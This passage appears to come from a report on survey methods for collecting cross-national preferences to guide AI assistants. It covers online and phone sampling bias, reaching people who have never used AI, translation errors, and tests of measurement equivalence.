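Others reuse these averages. Stanford HAI's widely read yearly review, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), relies on the Ipsos AI Monitor in its section on global opinion. Castorena and colleagues complain that companies and academics often call online samples in Latin America "nationally representative".

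### How much this matters for AI preferences

The evidence so far shows that the people on these panels differ from the population. Whether this skews the panels' answers about AI responses depends on the question. Poorer and richer people may disagree about caste quotas or obedience to parents but still agree that a recipe should list the ingredients first.

Opt-in samples are more reliable for experiments, in which people are randomly shown different versions of a question, than for estimating how common a view is. Boas and colleagues repeated several experiments that others had run on national probability samples. The effects often differed in size from the original results but always went in the same direction. A developer could therefore learn something from a panel about whether a shorter answer, or one that mentions God, raises people's ratings in India, but the panel would be a poor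 guide to how many Indians want such an answer.

A developer could measure the error directly by putting the same ten comparisons to two samples in one country, in the same language and the same months. One sample would be 1,200 adults drawn at random and interviewed at home, and the other would be 1,000 members of an opt-in panel. The interviewers would also ask whether each person uses the internet. If a third do, the home sample would include about 400 internet users and 800 non-users, enough to detect differences of about 10 points even after allowing for neighbours who resemble each other.

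Comparing the panel with online people interviewed at home would show how much error comes from the company's recruiting. The company could reduce that error by trying harder to recruit less educated members. Comparing online and offline people with the same schooling would show the error that weighting can't correct. The online people interviewed at home should read the responses on a tablet, because panel members read them on their own screens. Otherwise the two samples might differ only because one group heard the text and the other read it.

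When Gallup publishes its 140-country results, a developer could run a cheaper test, without new in-home interviews, by putting the same questions to online panels in Brazil, India and Nigeria and comparing the answers. At the Qualtrics price of about $6 a person, surveying 1,000 people in each country would cost about $18,000 in total. The questions cover people's feelings about AI and their use of it, so a panel could match Gallup's results and still poorly represent which AI responses people want.

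The fuller test should include some comparisons where schooling, religion or caste probably matters, such as the diagnosis question, and some where it probably doesn't, such as the length of an answer. If panels misrepresent the population only on the first kind, developers could keep using them for the second and spend their fieldwork money on the first.

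## Reaching people who are offline or have never used AI

Researchers in poorer countries have worked for years on ways to reach people without internet access that are cheaper than home visits, and most of these methods use the phone. A developer who used them would still have to work out what to ask a person who has never heard of AI.

### Four ways to reach someone offline

Home interviews reach the most people but usually cost the most. In the invented country, a firm wanted 1,200 interviews in 150 areas. If ten teams, each with four interviewers and a supervisor, finish one area a day, the fieldwork takes 15 days. With five days of training, the 50 staff work 20 days each, or 1,000 paid days in total. That is about 0.83 paid days per interview, not counting vehicles and lodging.

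If ten people phone 1,200 respondents from an office, each completing eight shorter interviews a day after the same training, the job takes 200 days of work, or 0.17 days per interview. Both speeds are guesses, and phone interviewers spend a lot of time calling numbers that nobody answers. But Gourlay, Ambel and colleagues, who reviewed the World Bank's phone surveys in Africa, also conclude that combining phone and in-person surveys costs substantially less per unit than in-person surveys alone.

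Phone surveys save money, but they can miss many people in low-income countries, where only 57% of people aged 10 and over own a mobile phone. If the other 43% differ from phone owners by 20 points on a question, even a perfect survey of owners will be off by 8.6 points for the whole population. Some people without a phone can borrow one, which helps a little.

A survey firm also needs numbers to call. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Remote Data Collection Modes* (2020), a review by a research non-profit, and the organisation's later guidance describe the main sources:

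- In random-digit dialling, a computer generates numbers that fit the country's format. Many are dead, and a person with two SIM cards has twice the chance of a call.
- A mobile operator can supply a list of active numbers, from which the firm draws at random. The list leaves out customers of other operators.
- Interviewers can collect numbers during a face-to-face survey, and the firm calls the same households later.

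In a live call, an interviewer reads the questions, while in an automated voice call, a recording reads them and the person answers by pressing keys. Both work for people who can't read, but only an interviewer can explain a word or notice that someone is confused. *Design and Field Methods of the ARISE Network COVID-19 Rapid Monitoring Survey*, which describes a phone survey in several African countries, reports that live calls are similar in quality to home interviews and lose the fewest respondents over time of any phone method. Automated calls are cheap enough to make by the hundred thousand, but they have to be short because people can hang up on a recording without being rude, and those who stay to the end may be unrepresentative.

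Local intermediaries, such as the libraries and faith groups that hosted members of the Global Assembly, can do much more than a caller, including providing an internet connection and a translator and sitting with someone for hours. In the assembly, however, some hosts recruited friends or colleagues. A developer could avoid this by drawing the names itself and asking hosts only to make introductions and help on the day.

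| | Who it reaches | Practical length | Relative cost | Likely effect on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home interview | Almost anyone living in a household | About an hour | High | People may say what they think the visitor wants to hear |
| Live phone call | People with a phone and a signal | Perhaps 15 to 30 minutes | Much lower | Similar, though the caller can't see who else is listening |
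| Automated voice call | Phone users willing to answer a recording | A few minutes | Lowest | More private, but nobody can clear up a misunderstanding |
| Local intermediary | People the host knows or is asked to find | Hours, over several days | Varies with the support given | The host's opinions may influence the participant's |

### What phone samples in Africa miss

The World Bank's phone surveys in sub-Saharan Africa are a good test of the method because researchers already know a lot about the people who didn't answer. National statistical agencies had interviewed a probability sample of households face to face, much as Afrobarometer does. When the pandemic stopped home visits in 2020, the agencies began phoning the same households. The programme has since covered six countries and completed more than 200,000 interviews.

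Brubaker, Kilic and Wollburg (2021), in *Representativeness of individual-level data in COVID-19 phone surveys*, compared phone survey respondents in Ethiopia, Malawi, Nigeria and Uganda with the adults in the earlier surveys. Respondents were older and better educated on average, and more likely to own a non-farm business and to be the head of the household or the head's spouse. Brubaker and colleagues attribute this to uneven phone ownership and to how the surveys selected respondents.

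Which member of a household a survey interviews could matter a great deal for setting AI's values. For example, suppose a survey asks whether an assistant should answer a schoolgirl's question about contraception. If heads of household and their spouses made up 60% of adults, and 30% of them said yes compared with 60% of everyone else, interviewing only heads and spouses would put support at 30%, when support among all adults was 42%.

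True figure: 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 60% = 42%

Phone survey in which 90% of respondents are heads or spouses: 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 60% = 33%

Nine points are lost even though every household has a phone and answers it. The caller could list all the adults in the household and ask to speak to one chosen at random, as Gallup's interviewers do at the door. That makes the call longer and often means calling again, and a daughter may not speak freely on her father's phone.

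Opt-in panels in poorer countries tend to have too many young people, while these phone samples have too few. Combining the two could cancel out the age errors, but the combined sample would still favour people with more schooling, because both methods do.

Researchers have more information for weighting here than in an online panel, because the earlier visit recorded each household's size, schooling and work. They can estimate how likely each kind of person was to answer and give more weight to those who were less likely to. *Reducing Bias in Phone Survey Samples* (Ambel, McGee and Tsegay, 2021) examines this kind of reweighting in the same four countries. Reweighting can correct for differences recorded during the visit but, as with online panels, not for other differences between the people the survey reaches and those it misses.

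People also drop out as the calls continue. Gourlay and colleagues found that these losses were not negligible but had not significantly biased the sample.

Surveyors can also reach people without phones by giving them phones. In the World Bank's "Listening to" surveys, interviewers gave people mobile phones and SIM cards during the first visit and told them to expect calls. The World Bank's handbook *Mobile Phone Panel Surveys in Developing Countries* (2016) also covers distributing solar chargers for homes without electricity.

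This arrangement looks well suited to collecting preferences because the expensive visit happens only once. PRISM limited responses to 50 words, and a caller can read two of them aloud in about 40 seconds. With the request and the person's answer, a comparison might take a minute and a half, so ten would fit in 15 minutes. If 1,000 people each completed twelve monthly calls, they would make 120,000 comparisons, about half as many as in the Community Alignment dataset. A basic phone would be a better gift than a smartphone, which would turn offline people into internet users. But after a year of judging AI responses, the participants would no longer be typical of people who have never used AI.

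### UNDP's survey by phone

For the United Nations Development Programme's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development*, the polling agency GeoPoll surveyed attitudes to AI among about 1,000 people in each of 21 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. It phoned people in 19 of the countries, including Bangladesh, Comoros, Nigeria and Pakistan, and used web panels in Germany and the United States.

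UNDP's data are closer to a quota sample of phone owners than to a probability sample of adults. GeoPoll dialled random numbers only "in some cases" and then applied quotas for age, gender and education. UNDP's description of the data as nationally representative is therefore too strong.

The education quota still improves on most panels. Suppose 43% of a country's adults have no more than primary schooling, but only 20% of those who pick up the phone do. To fill 430 of 1,000 places with this group, the agency needs 2,150 people to pick up, and it turns away 1,150 people with more schooling because their places are full. An online panel may not have enough members with so little schooling to fill the quota. But the 430 all own phones, and may have different views from people with the same schooling and no phone. Even a phone survey that selected people at random was far off in the Indian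 vaccination test.

Surveying some countries by phone and others online also complicates comparisons between them. If 60% of Nigerians on the phone and 50% of Americans on a web panel say they trust AI, some of the gap could come from Nigerians being polite to a caller. The German and American panels were probability-based, so they avoid the worst problems of opt-in panels, but that doesn't make typed answers equivalent to spoken ones. Gourlay and colleagues list methods of correcting for such effects as a priority for future research.

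A developer can measure how calling people rather than visiting them affects their answers within a country by assigning people at random to a call or a visit. With 600 people in each group, the test would detect differences of about 6 percentage points. If the visits are clustered in villages, a difference would have to be somewhat larger to be detected.

### Whether people who have never used AI have opinions about it

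Reaching people is only useful if they can answer the questions. In the typical middle-income country Pew surveyed, 28% of adults had heard nothing about AI, and about a third weren't sure how it would affect jobs. People who have just learned that AI exists may honestly be unsure.

Gallup's first results separate people who have never heard of AI from those who have heard of it but never used it. The figures for Bangladesh come from Prothom Alo's *বাংলাদেশে ৬৪% মানুষ এআই সম্পর্কে জানে না*, a Bangladeshi newspaper report, and those for other countries come from the same report, Crónica and the New York Times. Gallup asks for opinions only from people who have heard of AI, and the last column shows how many of those who gave opinions had never used it.

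| | Never heard of AI | Heard of it, never used it | Have used it | Non-users among those who gave opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malawi | 88% | 9% | 3% | 77% |
| Bangladesh | 64% | 26% | 10% | 72% |
| Brazil | 19% | 41% | 40% | 51% |
| United States | 2% | 30% | 68% | 31% |
| Singapore | 4% | 17% | 79% | 18% |

Gallup's data on opinions about AI in Bangladesh therefore come from about 360 of its 1,000 respondents, roughly 260 of whom have never used AI. The American figure describes nearly all adults, most of whom have used AI, so comparing the two countries' headline figures means comparing different kinds of people.

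(The figures for the typical country need care. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports a median of 81% who had heard of AI and 43% who used it daily. The 43% must be people who have ever used it, since the other 57% never had.)

A survey held in poorer countries can still miss people who don't use AI. The 2026 youth survey that allAfrica published covered 1,864 people aged 18 to 35, mostly in ten African and South Asian countries, and two-thirds of them used AI every day. In Kenya and Nigeria, two of the ten, Gallup found that only about 23% and 20% of people had ever tried AI. People aged 18 to 35 are roughly half of those old enough for Gallup's survey, so even if everyone who had tried AI were in that age group, fewer than half of the group would have tried it. The youth survey's findings on data costs and language are useful, but they come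 from people who already have access.

Gallup's best evidence on non-users comes from the 48 test interviews it held before the survey. Some participants had heard of AI but never used it, a group Gallup calls "aware nonusers". Lau and Nugroho write that these nonusers knew less than users, but that many gave reasoned answers. One Indian nonuser explained that AI tools improve with more training data.

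The interviews also led Gallup to name familiar tools instead of defining AI abstractly. In South Africa, some participants already called every AI tool "ChatGPT".

The evidence on non-users is encouraging but thin. It comes from interviews with about 12 people in each of four countries, some of whom used AI. The interviewers also had time to ask follow-up questions and hear people's reasoning, while an ordinary survey only records a yes or a no. Gallup said it would monitor how well non-users understood the questions during the 2026 fieldwork before drawing firm conclusions. The press reports on the first 37 countries give figures for non-users but don't mention that check.

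Surveys could measure how settled people's opinions are by asking some respondents the same yes-or-no question again two weeks later. If 70% of them hold a steady opinion and the rest guess, about 85% will give the same answer twice (the 70% plus half of the other 30%). If everyone guesses, about half will. Comparing the rates for AI users and non-users in the same country would show how much less settled the non-users' opinions are.

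Even a consistent answer may reflect something other than a person's view of AI. Negative feelings about AI outweighed positive ones in Egypt, Palestine and the United States. Gallup's Pablo Diego-Rosell told Gault that people who already have a lot of worry and stress may carry it over to their view of a technology, and that the data can't separate the two. The risk is presumably greatest among people who have no experience of AI to weigh against their mood.

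Leaving these people out can skew a survey by sex and age. In some countries, women are more likely than men to know nothing about AI. Pew Research Center also found that in Indonesia, the share who had heard a lot about AI rose by 19 percentage points in a year among younger adults but didn't change among people aged 50 and over. If surveys skip everyone who hasn't heard of AI, they will increasingly miss older people, however carefully the firm draws its sample.

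### What to ask

Interviewers can ask people who have never heard of AI how a stranger should give advice. For example, they can ask whether a doctor should tell the family about a serious diagnosis before telling the patient, without mentioning AI. Almost anyone can answer such a question, in person or by phone. But PRISM found that people's general statements only weakly matched the AI responses they later chose, and someone may accept from a doctor what they would resent from a chatbot. Asking half the sample about a doctor and the other half about "a computer program that answers questions" would show how much people's answers depend on who or what is giving the advice.

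Reading AI responses aloud to people comes closer to what a developer needs. A tenant in Dhaka can say which of two eviction letters she would rather receive, or that she wouldn't want a machine to write either, without knowing what a language model is. Interviewers should always offer that last answer, because a forced choice would hide it.

Comparing responses is harder by ear than in writing, because people can't look back at the first response while hearing the second. Suppose 70% of people prefer response B, but a fifth of the sample pick whichever response they heard last. B wins 76% of the time if the interviewer always reads it second, and 56% if it always comes first. Reading the responses in random order gives 66%, which is slightly too low but gives neither response an advantage from its position. Keeping responses short and offering to repeat them both help. But short responses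 also limit what a developer can learn, because a 50-word answer about a father's illness leaves out much of what people might object to in a longer one.

A demonstration is probably the most informative option. An interviewer brings a tablet to the house, the person asks the assistant something out loud in their own language, and they discuss the reply before the interview questions begin. This takes a visit or a local host, and perhaps 20 minutes of an hour-long interview. It gives people some experience to draw on, but the choice of example can decide the result. A farmer who watches the assistant identify a crop disease will form a different opinion from one who watches it write a letter to his landlord. If the assistant speaks his language badly, he may reject it for that reason, and the developer would learn nothing about his values.

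None of the preference datasets described so far was designed to reach offline people. Gallup, Pew and UNDP reached some of them, but mainly asked about awareness, use and attitudes rather than having them choose between responses. The home survey proposed for testing online panels could fill part of this gap if interviewers read the comparisons aloud to the roughly 800 people without internet access. The interviewers could first show the assistant to a random half of this group. If the two halves chose differently, the developer would have to decide whether to follow the preferences people have now or the ones they form after a short introduction to the assistant.

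## Language coverage and the comparability of translated questions

Before an interviewer can read two eviction letters aloud to a tenant in Dhaka and ask which she prefers, someone has to translate them into Bengali. A developer who compares her choice with that of a tenant in Lagos has to trust that each letter had the same meaning in both interviews.

### Who can answer in their own language

People speak about 7,000 languages, but a survey doesn't need to cover them all, since roughly two dozen are the mother tongues of about half the world's people. Gallup's World Poll uses more than 145, about 2% of the total, and those probably reach a large majority of adults.

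The World Values Survey translates its questionnaire into any language that 15% or more of a country's people speak. This works well where one or two languages dominate, but can leave out many people where small languages are common. Suppose 40% of a country's adults speak one language, 20% speak a second, and the rest speak three others with shares of 14%, 14% and 12%. The rule requires only the two largest. If half of the remaining 40% know one of those two well enough to be interviewed, the survey misses 20% of adults. If those adults differ from everyone else by 30 points on some question, the national figure is 6 points off. The missing adults probably have the least schooling, because most people learn a second language at school.

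AI preference data cover far fewer languages. Zhang and colleagues describe existing preference datasets as "almost exclusively in English". Their own Community Alignment data cover five languages, and PRISM and OpenAI's exercise both required English. Anthropic was able to interview people in 70 languages because Claude conducted the interviews, but it asked about their hopes and worries and didn't have them choose between responses.

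About 1.5 billion people speak English, less than a fifth of humanity. In India's 2011 census, about 11% of people reported speaking English and 57% Hindi, counting second and third languages. If 60% of English-speaking Indians and 40% of all others wanted an assistant to encourage a woman to take a job abroad against her father's wishes, the figure for all Indians would be about 42%, but a perfect sample of English speakers would give 60%.

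Adding Hindi helps a great deal in this example. If the two languages together reach 60% of Indians, the estimate falls to about 44%. But that assumes Tamil and Bengali speakers think like Hindi speakers with similar schooling. If they don't, only adding more languages will help.

Requiring English also makes the answers less reliable. This probably helps explain why so many of the Indians whom Boas and colleagues surveyed missed a hidden instruction.

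### How survey teams translate

The procedure that survey specialists now generally recommend is team translation, which the survey researcher Janet Harkness did much to develop. It has five steps:

1. *Translate.* Two people translate the questionnaire separately.
2. *Review.* They compare their versions line by line with somebody who knows how survey questions work.
3. *Adjudicate.* One person with authority over the questionnaire settles whatever the others couldn't.
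4. *Pretest.* Interviewers try the result on a small number of people and ask them what they thought each question meant.
5. *Document.* The team writes down each decision and the reason for it, so that the next round doesn't change the wording by accident.

A survey might ask whether a medical chatbot should tell the family about a grave diagnosis before it tells the patient. One translator might choose a word for "family" that means the household, and the other a word that includes uncles and cousins. One might translate "grave" with a word meaning "serious", and the other with a word meaning "fatal". The review reveals both differences, and the adjudicator may well find that the English question was itself vague. The pretest could then show that some people take "chatbot" to mean a person at a call centre.

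An older check is back-translation, in which a second translator translates the finished version back into English and the researcher compares the two English texts. It is inexpensive and suits a researcher who can't read the other language, but the researcher never examines the text that respondents will hear. A stiff word-for-word translation looks perfect once it is back in English. A skilled back-translator may also correct a mistake without noticing, by guessing what the original said.

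### Military rule and military rules

In 2001, 99% of Vietnamese respondents said in the World Values Survey that they favoured military rule. Five years later, a third did. Kurzman (2014), a sociologist, compared the local questionnaires in an article on Good Authority, a political science website, and concluded that a change in translation was the most likely cause. The English item was "Having the army rule". The table gives his English translations of the question asked in five countries, and the share who approved in each.

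| | Earlier wording | Approved | Later wording | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam (2001, 2006) | The role of the military | 99% | Not located; probably more accurate | A third |
| Iran (2000, 2007) | Strong government | Five sixths | Military government | A third |
| Albania (1998, 2002) | Having military rules | Five sixths | Having a military regime | An eighth |
| Indonesia (2001, 2006) | Having clear rules concerning the armed forces | 96% | The same, without "clear" | 95% |
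| Jordan (2001, 2007) | Army rule | 59% | Unchanged | 74% |

The Vietnamese translation had more errors of the same kind. The item about a strong leader who needn't bother with parliament and elections was translated as "the role of a leader", and approval later fell from 99% to 9%. Jordan, where the translation was plain both times, probably had the best claim to being the country most favourable to army rule. A preference dataset built on the 2001 answers would have taught a model that nearly every Vietnamese person wanted a military government.

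Back-translation would have caught the Vietnamese error at once if anyone had acted on the result, but the Peruvian case is harder. The survey asked which qualities children should learn at home. In 1996 it translated "unselfishness" as "pensar en los otros, altruismo" (thinking of others, altruism), and 16% of Peruvians chose it. Five years later the translation was "solidaridad", and 50% chose it. The 1996 version does better in back-translation because it comes back as almost a definition of unselfishness, whereas "solidarity" looks like a mistake. But ordinary Peruvians may well use "solidaridad" for this quality and find "altruismo" bookish. Only people who speak Peruvian Spanish can judge that, which is why the team procedure includes them.

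Kurzman found these cases by looking for extreme results and for opinions that changed implausibly fast. Anybody can run that check on a survey with several rounds if the organisers publish the local questionnaires. The World Values Survey publishes most of them, but according to Kurzman, neither Pew nor Gallup made theirs widely available in 2014.

People can understand a word differently even when it is translated correctly. Welzel and Kirsch (2017), in *Democracy Misunderstood*, argue that many people who say they support democracy understand it in authoritarian ways, which would explain why support for democracy is often high in undemocratic countries. One question Durmus and colleagues asked their model was whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. Some of the gap between Russians and Americans on this question may come from different ideas of what "a good democracy"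 is.

"AI" is also a word of this sort. After its test interviews, Gallup chose example tools to suit each country. This is sensible, since identical examples would be unfamiliar to many people, but respondents in Colombia and India therefore don't hear quite the same question. Lau and Nugroho say that Gallup will monitor whether the definition produces comparable answers across its 140 countries. In the test interviews, "daily" users included both people who opened a chatbot once a day and people who used one constantly. The two groups felt very differently about AI, so Gallup added finer categories at the top of the scale.

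### A model of how people answer

Survey statisticians have a formal way to check whether a set of questions works alike in two places. It needs several questions about the same attitude. Suppose a survey measures how far people think adults should defer to their parents, with three statements that respondents rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- An adult should ask her parents before taking a job abroad.
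- Grown children should live near ageing parents.
- A parent's wishes matter more than a career.

For each statement, the model is:

answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error

The attitude can't be observed directly and is measured from a reference point set to 0. The loading is the number of points by which the answer rises when the attitude rises by 1. The intercept is the expected answer from a person whose attitude is exactly 0. The error covers everything else that affects the answer, such as mood or a misheard word. Each statement has its own intercept and loading, which may differ between countries or languages. Measurement equivalence means that they are the same across countries and languages, so two people with the same attitude give the same answer on average.

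Suppose the average attitude is 0.5 in both country A and country B, and the first statement has a loading of 0.8 in both. Suppose also that the translators in B wrote "talk to her parents" where the original has "ask". The translated statement is easier to agree with, so its intercept is 3.4 in B, compared with 3.0 in A.

Country A: 3.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 3.4

Country B: 3.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 3.8

The survey shows a 0.4-point gap between two countries whose people hold the same views. With 1,200 interviews in each country and a standard deviation of one point, the gap is about ten times its standard error, so a researcher using an ordinary significance test would wrongly conclude that people in B are more deferential. Interviewing more people would make that conclusion look more certain.

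Researchers distinguish levels of equivalence, each allowing different comparisons. The table follows *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023), a review of the field.

| Level | What must be the same in every group | What a researcher may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same statements reflect the same attitude | Nothing between groups |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How strongly the attitude goes with other things, such as age |
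| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Also the average attitude |

Metric equivalence matters when a developer asks, for example, which country's generations differ most. If old and young differ by 1 in attitude in both countries, but the loading is 0.8 in A and 0.4 in B, their answers differ by 0.8 points in A and 0.4 in B. The generation gap then looks half as big in B as in A, even though the two gaps are equal.

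To test for equivalence, researchers fit the model three times. They first let loadings and intercepts differ between countries, then force the loadings to be equal, then the intercepts as well. If a standard measure of fit, which runs from 0 to 1, falls by more than about 0.01 at some step, they reject the level of equivalence tested at that step. Full scalar equivalence rarely holds in survey data, particularly when the data cover many countries. A 2014 review cited by Leitgöb and colleagues found that few comparative studies in sociology and political science had tested for it.

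Many researchers settle for partial equivalence, in which at least two statements have the same loadings and intercepts everywhere. Simulation studies have reached different conclusions about whether two are always enough. In the example, if the second and third statements work the same way in A and B and show no gap, the researcher can infer that A and B have the same attitude and that something is wrong with the first statement.

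A shift that affects every statement equally is much harder to deal with. If people in B scored 0.4 higher on all three, the model's estimate of their attitude would be 0.5 higher (0.4 ÷ 0.8), and no test on those answers could distinguish a real difference in attitude from a distortion. The same problem affects any question that stands alone, because an intercept and an attitude can't both be estimated from a single average. Pew's question about whether people are more concerned or more excited about AI stands alone, so this method can't check whether the word for "concerned" is as strong in Indonesian as in English.

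### Habits of answering

One common cause of such an overall shift is response style, a habit of answering that has little to do with the question. Some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out. Others tend to choose the ends of a scale, or the middle.

Suppose 20% of a country's adults agree with every statement in a survey, and the rest are evenly split on whether an assistant should remember past conversations. Then 60% will agree that it should (the 20% plus half of the remaining 80%), and 60% will also agree that it should forget them. Averaging the 60% who agree with the first statement and the 40% who disagree with the second gives 50%, which matches the even split among the people who don't agree with everything. A survey with only the first statement would have shown a 60% majority for remembering.

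Asking people to choose between two responses avoids part of the problem of differing response styles, because there is no statement to agree with. It also removes differences in how generously people rate. If one PRISM participant rated every response 20 points higher than another did, both would still rank the responses in the same order. Response styles affect average ratings more, since someone who spreads scores from 0 to 100 moves an average about five times as much as someone who stays between 40 and 60.

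When people answer questions about themselves, researchers can use anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of an invented person whom everybody rates on the same scale. For example, a survey might ask people how much say they have over the way AI is used at work, from 1 (none) to 5 (a great deal). It might also describe Amina, who complained about software her employer installed to rank her performance and got no reply.

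| Average rating | Own say | Amina's say | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Country B | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Workers in B report having more say, but they also rate Amina as having more, so they seem to use the scale more generously. Relative to Amina, workers in A have more say. The political scientist Gary King and three co-authors introduced the method in 2004 with a similar comparison. Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than Mexican respondents did, but the order reversed once the researchers adjusted for the vignettes.

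Vignettes work only if people judge the person described by the standard they apply to themselves, and if they picture that person the same way across countries. Vignettes also have to be translated, which can introduce the same error they were meant to remove.

### Comparing countries when the test fails

When scalar equivalence fails, a researcher can still try to estimate average attitudes with the alignment method. Suppose the loadings are all 1, and people in B score higher than people in A by 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8 on the three statements. Two explanations fit the data equally well:

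- The attitudes are the same, and all three intercepts differ, by 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8.
- B's attitude is 0.4 higher, and only the third intercept differs, by 0.4.

Alignment selects the second explanation, on the principle that most questions probably work properly and a few don't. It roughly adds up the square roots of the differences between intercepts and looks for the smallest total. The total here is 0.6 for the second explanation and 2.2 for the first. Using square roots favours one large difference over several small ones. Minimising the squares would instead put B's attitude 0.53 higher and leave all three intercepts slightly different.

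If people in one group simply agree more with everything, alignment gives the wrong answer. Leitgöb and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that alignment works when fewer than 20% of the loadings and intercepts differ, though it has also done well in simulations where half of them differed.

Researchers can also treat small differences as harmless, for example by allowing loadings to vary by about 0.1 between countries. This suits data with many small discrepancies that cancel out. But the ranking of countries can change with the tolerance researchers choose, even when every version of the model fits the data well.

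Newer methods group countries so that the questions work similarly within each group. These groupings may be the most useful result available to a global AI developer. The developer might learn that it can compare answers between Colombia and Peru and between Japan and South Korea, but not between Colombia and Japan, and plan its decisions accordingly.

### The dispute over the World Values Survey

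Researchers have argued for a decade about whether the World Values Survey's best-known measures pass these tests, and whether it matters if they don't. The political scientists Alemán and Woods tested some of these measures and found that they were not equivalent across countries. One was the scale from survival to self-expression values, which Zhang and colleagues later used to vary their AI responses. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, recalls that he and a colleague had earlier tried much the same thing, but their models produced no solution because the countries differed too much.

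Welzel and Inglehart (2015) replied in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* that the test for measurement equivalence checks the wrong thing, which is whether the items in a scale are related to each other in the same way in every country. They think only a scale's links to other variables show whether it is valid. In their view, a scale of self-expression values works if it correlates with the things theory says it should, even if the answers within each country don't fit together neatly. In a reply that Rudnev posted as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel complains that the usual logic leads scholars to discard measures with strong and meaningful links of this kind.

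Part of the disagreement is about what a scale is. On the usual view, an underlying attitude causes the answers, as a fever raises the reading on several thermometers, so a question whose answers don't vary with the rest is faulty. On the alternative view, the answers make up the index, as health, schooling and income make up an index of human development, and they need not rise and fall together within every country. Rudnev sees Welzel and Inglehart's position as close to the second view.

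Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, a paper that first appeared online in 2021, added a mathematical argument. Scales have ends, and when nearly everybody in a country is close to one end, the answers can hardly vary together. Take two yes/no questions. If half of a country says yes to each, the correlation between them can be anything up to 1. If 50% say yes to the first and 95% to the second, it can't exceed 0.23:

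Most people who can say yes to both: 50%

Largest covariance: 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.025

Largest correlation: 0.025 ÷ √(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.23

A country where almost everyone accepts divorce will fail the equivalence test against one where opinion is divided, even if people in both understand the question. Welzel and his co-authors conclude that a failed test doesn't show that respondents misunderstood the question.

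Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, made three objections. First, they found too little theory behind the claim that the answers make up the index. Second, they pointed out that statisticians already have models for answers in a few ordered categories. These models treat a yes as a sign that the attitude has passed some threshold, so if 95% of people say yes, the threshold is low, but the estimated loading needn't be weaker. (The estimate will still be rough in a sample of 1,200, where only 60 people say no.) Third, they argued that a measure's links to other variables can't replace the invariance test, because comparing those links across countries already assumes that the measure is comparable.

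The Vietnamese data support that last objection. Inglehart and Welzel reported a weak correlation between support for democracy and countries' political institutions, and noted that it vanished without Vietnam. The mistranslated item made it look as if many people in an undemocratic country wanted army rule, which produced the kind of correlation that is supposed to show that a measure is valid. Inglehart and Welzel also suggested a cultural explanation for the Vietnamese result, that the army is a symbol of national liberation. This was reasonable, but the result probably came from a bad translation. Correcting the error would have supported their theory, which gave more weight to self-expression values than to stated support for democracy.

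In *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) reply that the failures are artefacts of scales with fixed endpoints and do not weaken an index's power to explain and predict.

That may be true for a political scientist studying 90 countries at once, since a mistake in one of them usually makes little difference to the pattern. But if a developer uses the Vietnamese figures to decide how an assistant talks to people in Vietnam, a mistake in those figures affects users there, however accurate the figures for other countries are. For this purpose, Meuleman and his co-authors have the better case. Still, the argument about the ends of scales is a good reason not to discard a country merely because it failed a test. *Don't let MI be misunderstood*, a preprint on measurement invariance, treats a lack of equivalence as a problem whose causes can be investigated, and the obvious place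 to start is the local questionnaire.

### When the responses are translated too

Translating a preference comparison involves translating the request and every response as well as the instructions. For the Community Alignment survey, professional translators translated the 60 requests and their prepared responses from English into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. Participants in Brazil therefore judged Portuguese translations of English texts.

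A translator's small choices can change which response most people choose. French and Hindi speakers use different pronouns for a friend and an elder, but the English "you" doesn't show which one to use. If the translator makes the religious reply to a bereaved person formal and the secular one familiar, some people will choose based on how polite each one sounds.

The formula that developers use to train reward models can be used to estimate how much a poor translation changes the results. If responses A and B are equally popular, their scores are equal and B wins 50% of the time. If a clumsy translation lowers B's score by 0.4 in one language, B wins 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.4), or about 40%, of the time in that language, and two countries with identical preferences look different. A flaw that lowers both scores equally doesn't change the win rate, because the formula uses only the difference between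 them. The same people should therefore translate all the responses to a request.

A developer could measure the effect of translation by commissioning two independent translations of some responses into the same language and showing each to a random half of the participants who read it. If the share of participants who prefer response B differs as much between two Hindi versions as it does between India and France, the difference between the countries is weak evidence that people there have different preferences.

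A model can write the responses directly in each language, which avoids translation, but then people in different countries judge different responses, because the values that models express vary with the language. Suppose 15% of English sets of four responses include a traditional one, as Zhang and colleagues found for ordinary sampling, and 50% of Hindi sets do. Out of 1,000 people in each language, 150 English speakers and 500 Hindi speakers could choose a traditional response. The Hindi speakers will look more traditional even if the two groups have the same preferences.

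Three recent projects have handled language in three ways:

| | Language in which people answered | Language of the training data | What may go missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | English, French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi | The same | In the survey, responses that a native writer would have thought of |
| PLURAL | The local language of each national survey | English | How people expect to be spoken to in their own language |
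| PALMs | The five Community Alignment languages | English, after translation | Tone, politeness and idiom |

In *PALMs*, Dey, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained the five PALMs models, one per country, on the Community Alignment dataset. They translated the non-English comparisons, about two-thirds of the dataset, into English so that language differences wouldn't confuse their comparison of training methods. They accept that the models therefore miss whatever people express only in their own language.

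Suppose 70 of 100 Brazilians choose response B, 45 for its advice and 25 because its Portuguese is warmer. The two responses sound equally warm in English, so the model counts all 70 choices as votes for the advice. A developer could use the explanations that some annotators gave to find the cases where tone decided their choice.

PLURAL has a similar weakness, because its comparisons are in English although people answered the underlying survey in their own languages. An assistant trained on it might learn that Indians value deference to parents without learning how a Hindi speaker would raise the subject with her father.

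### What machines could translate

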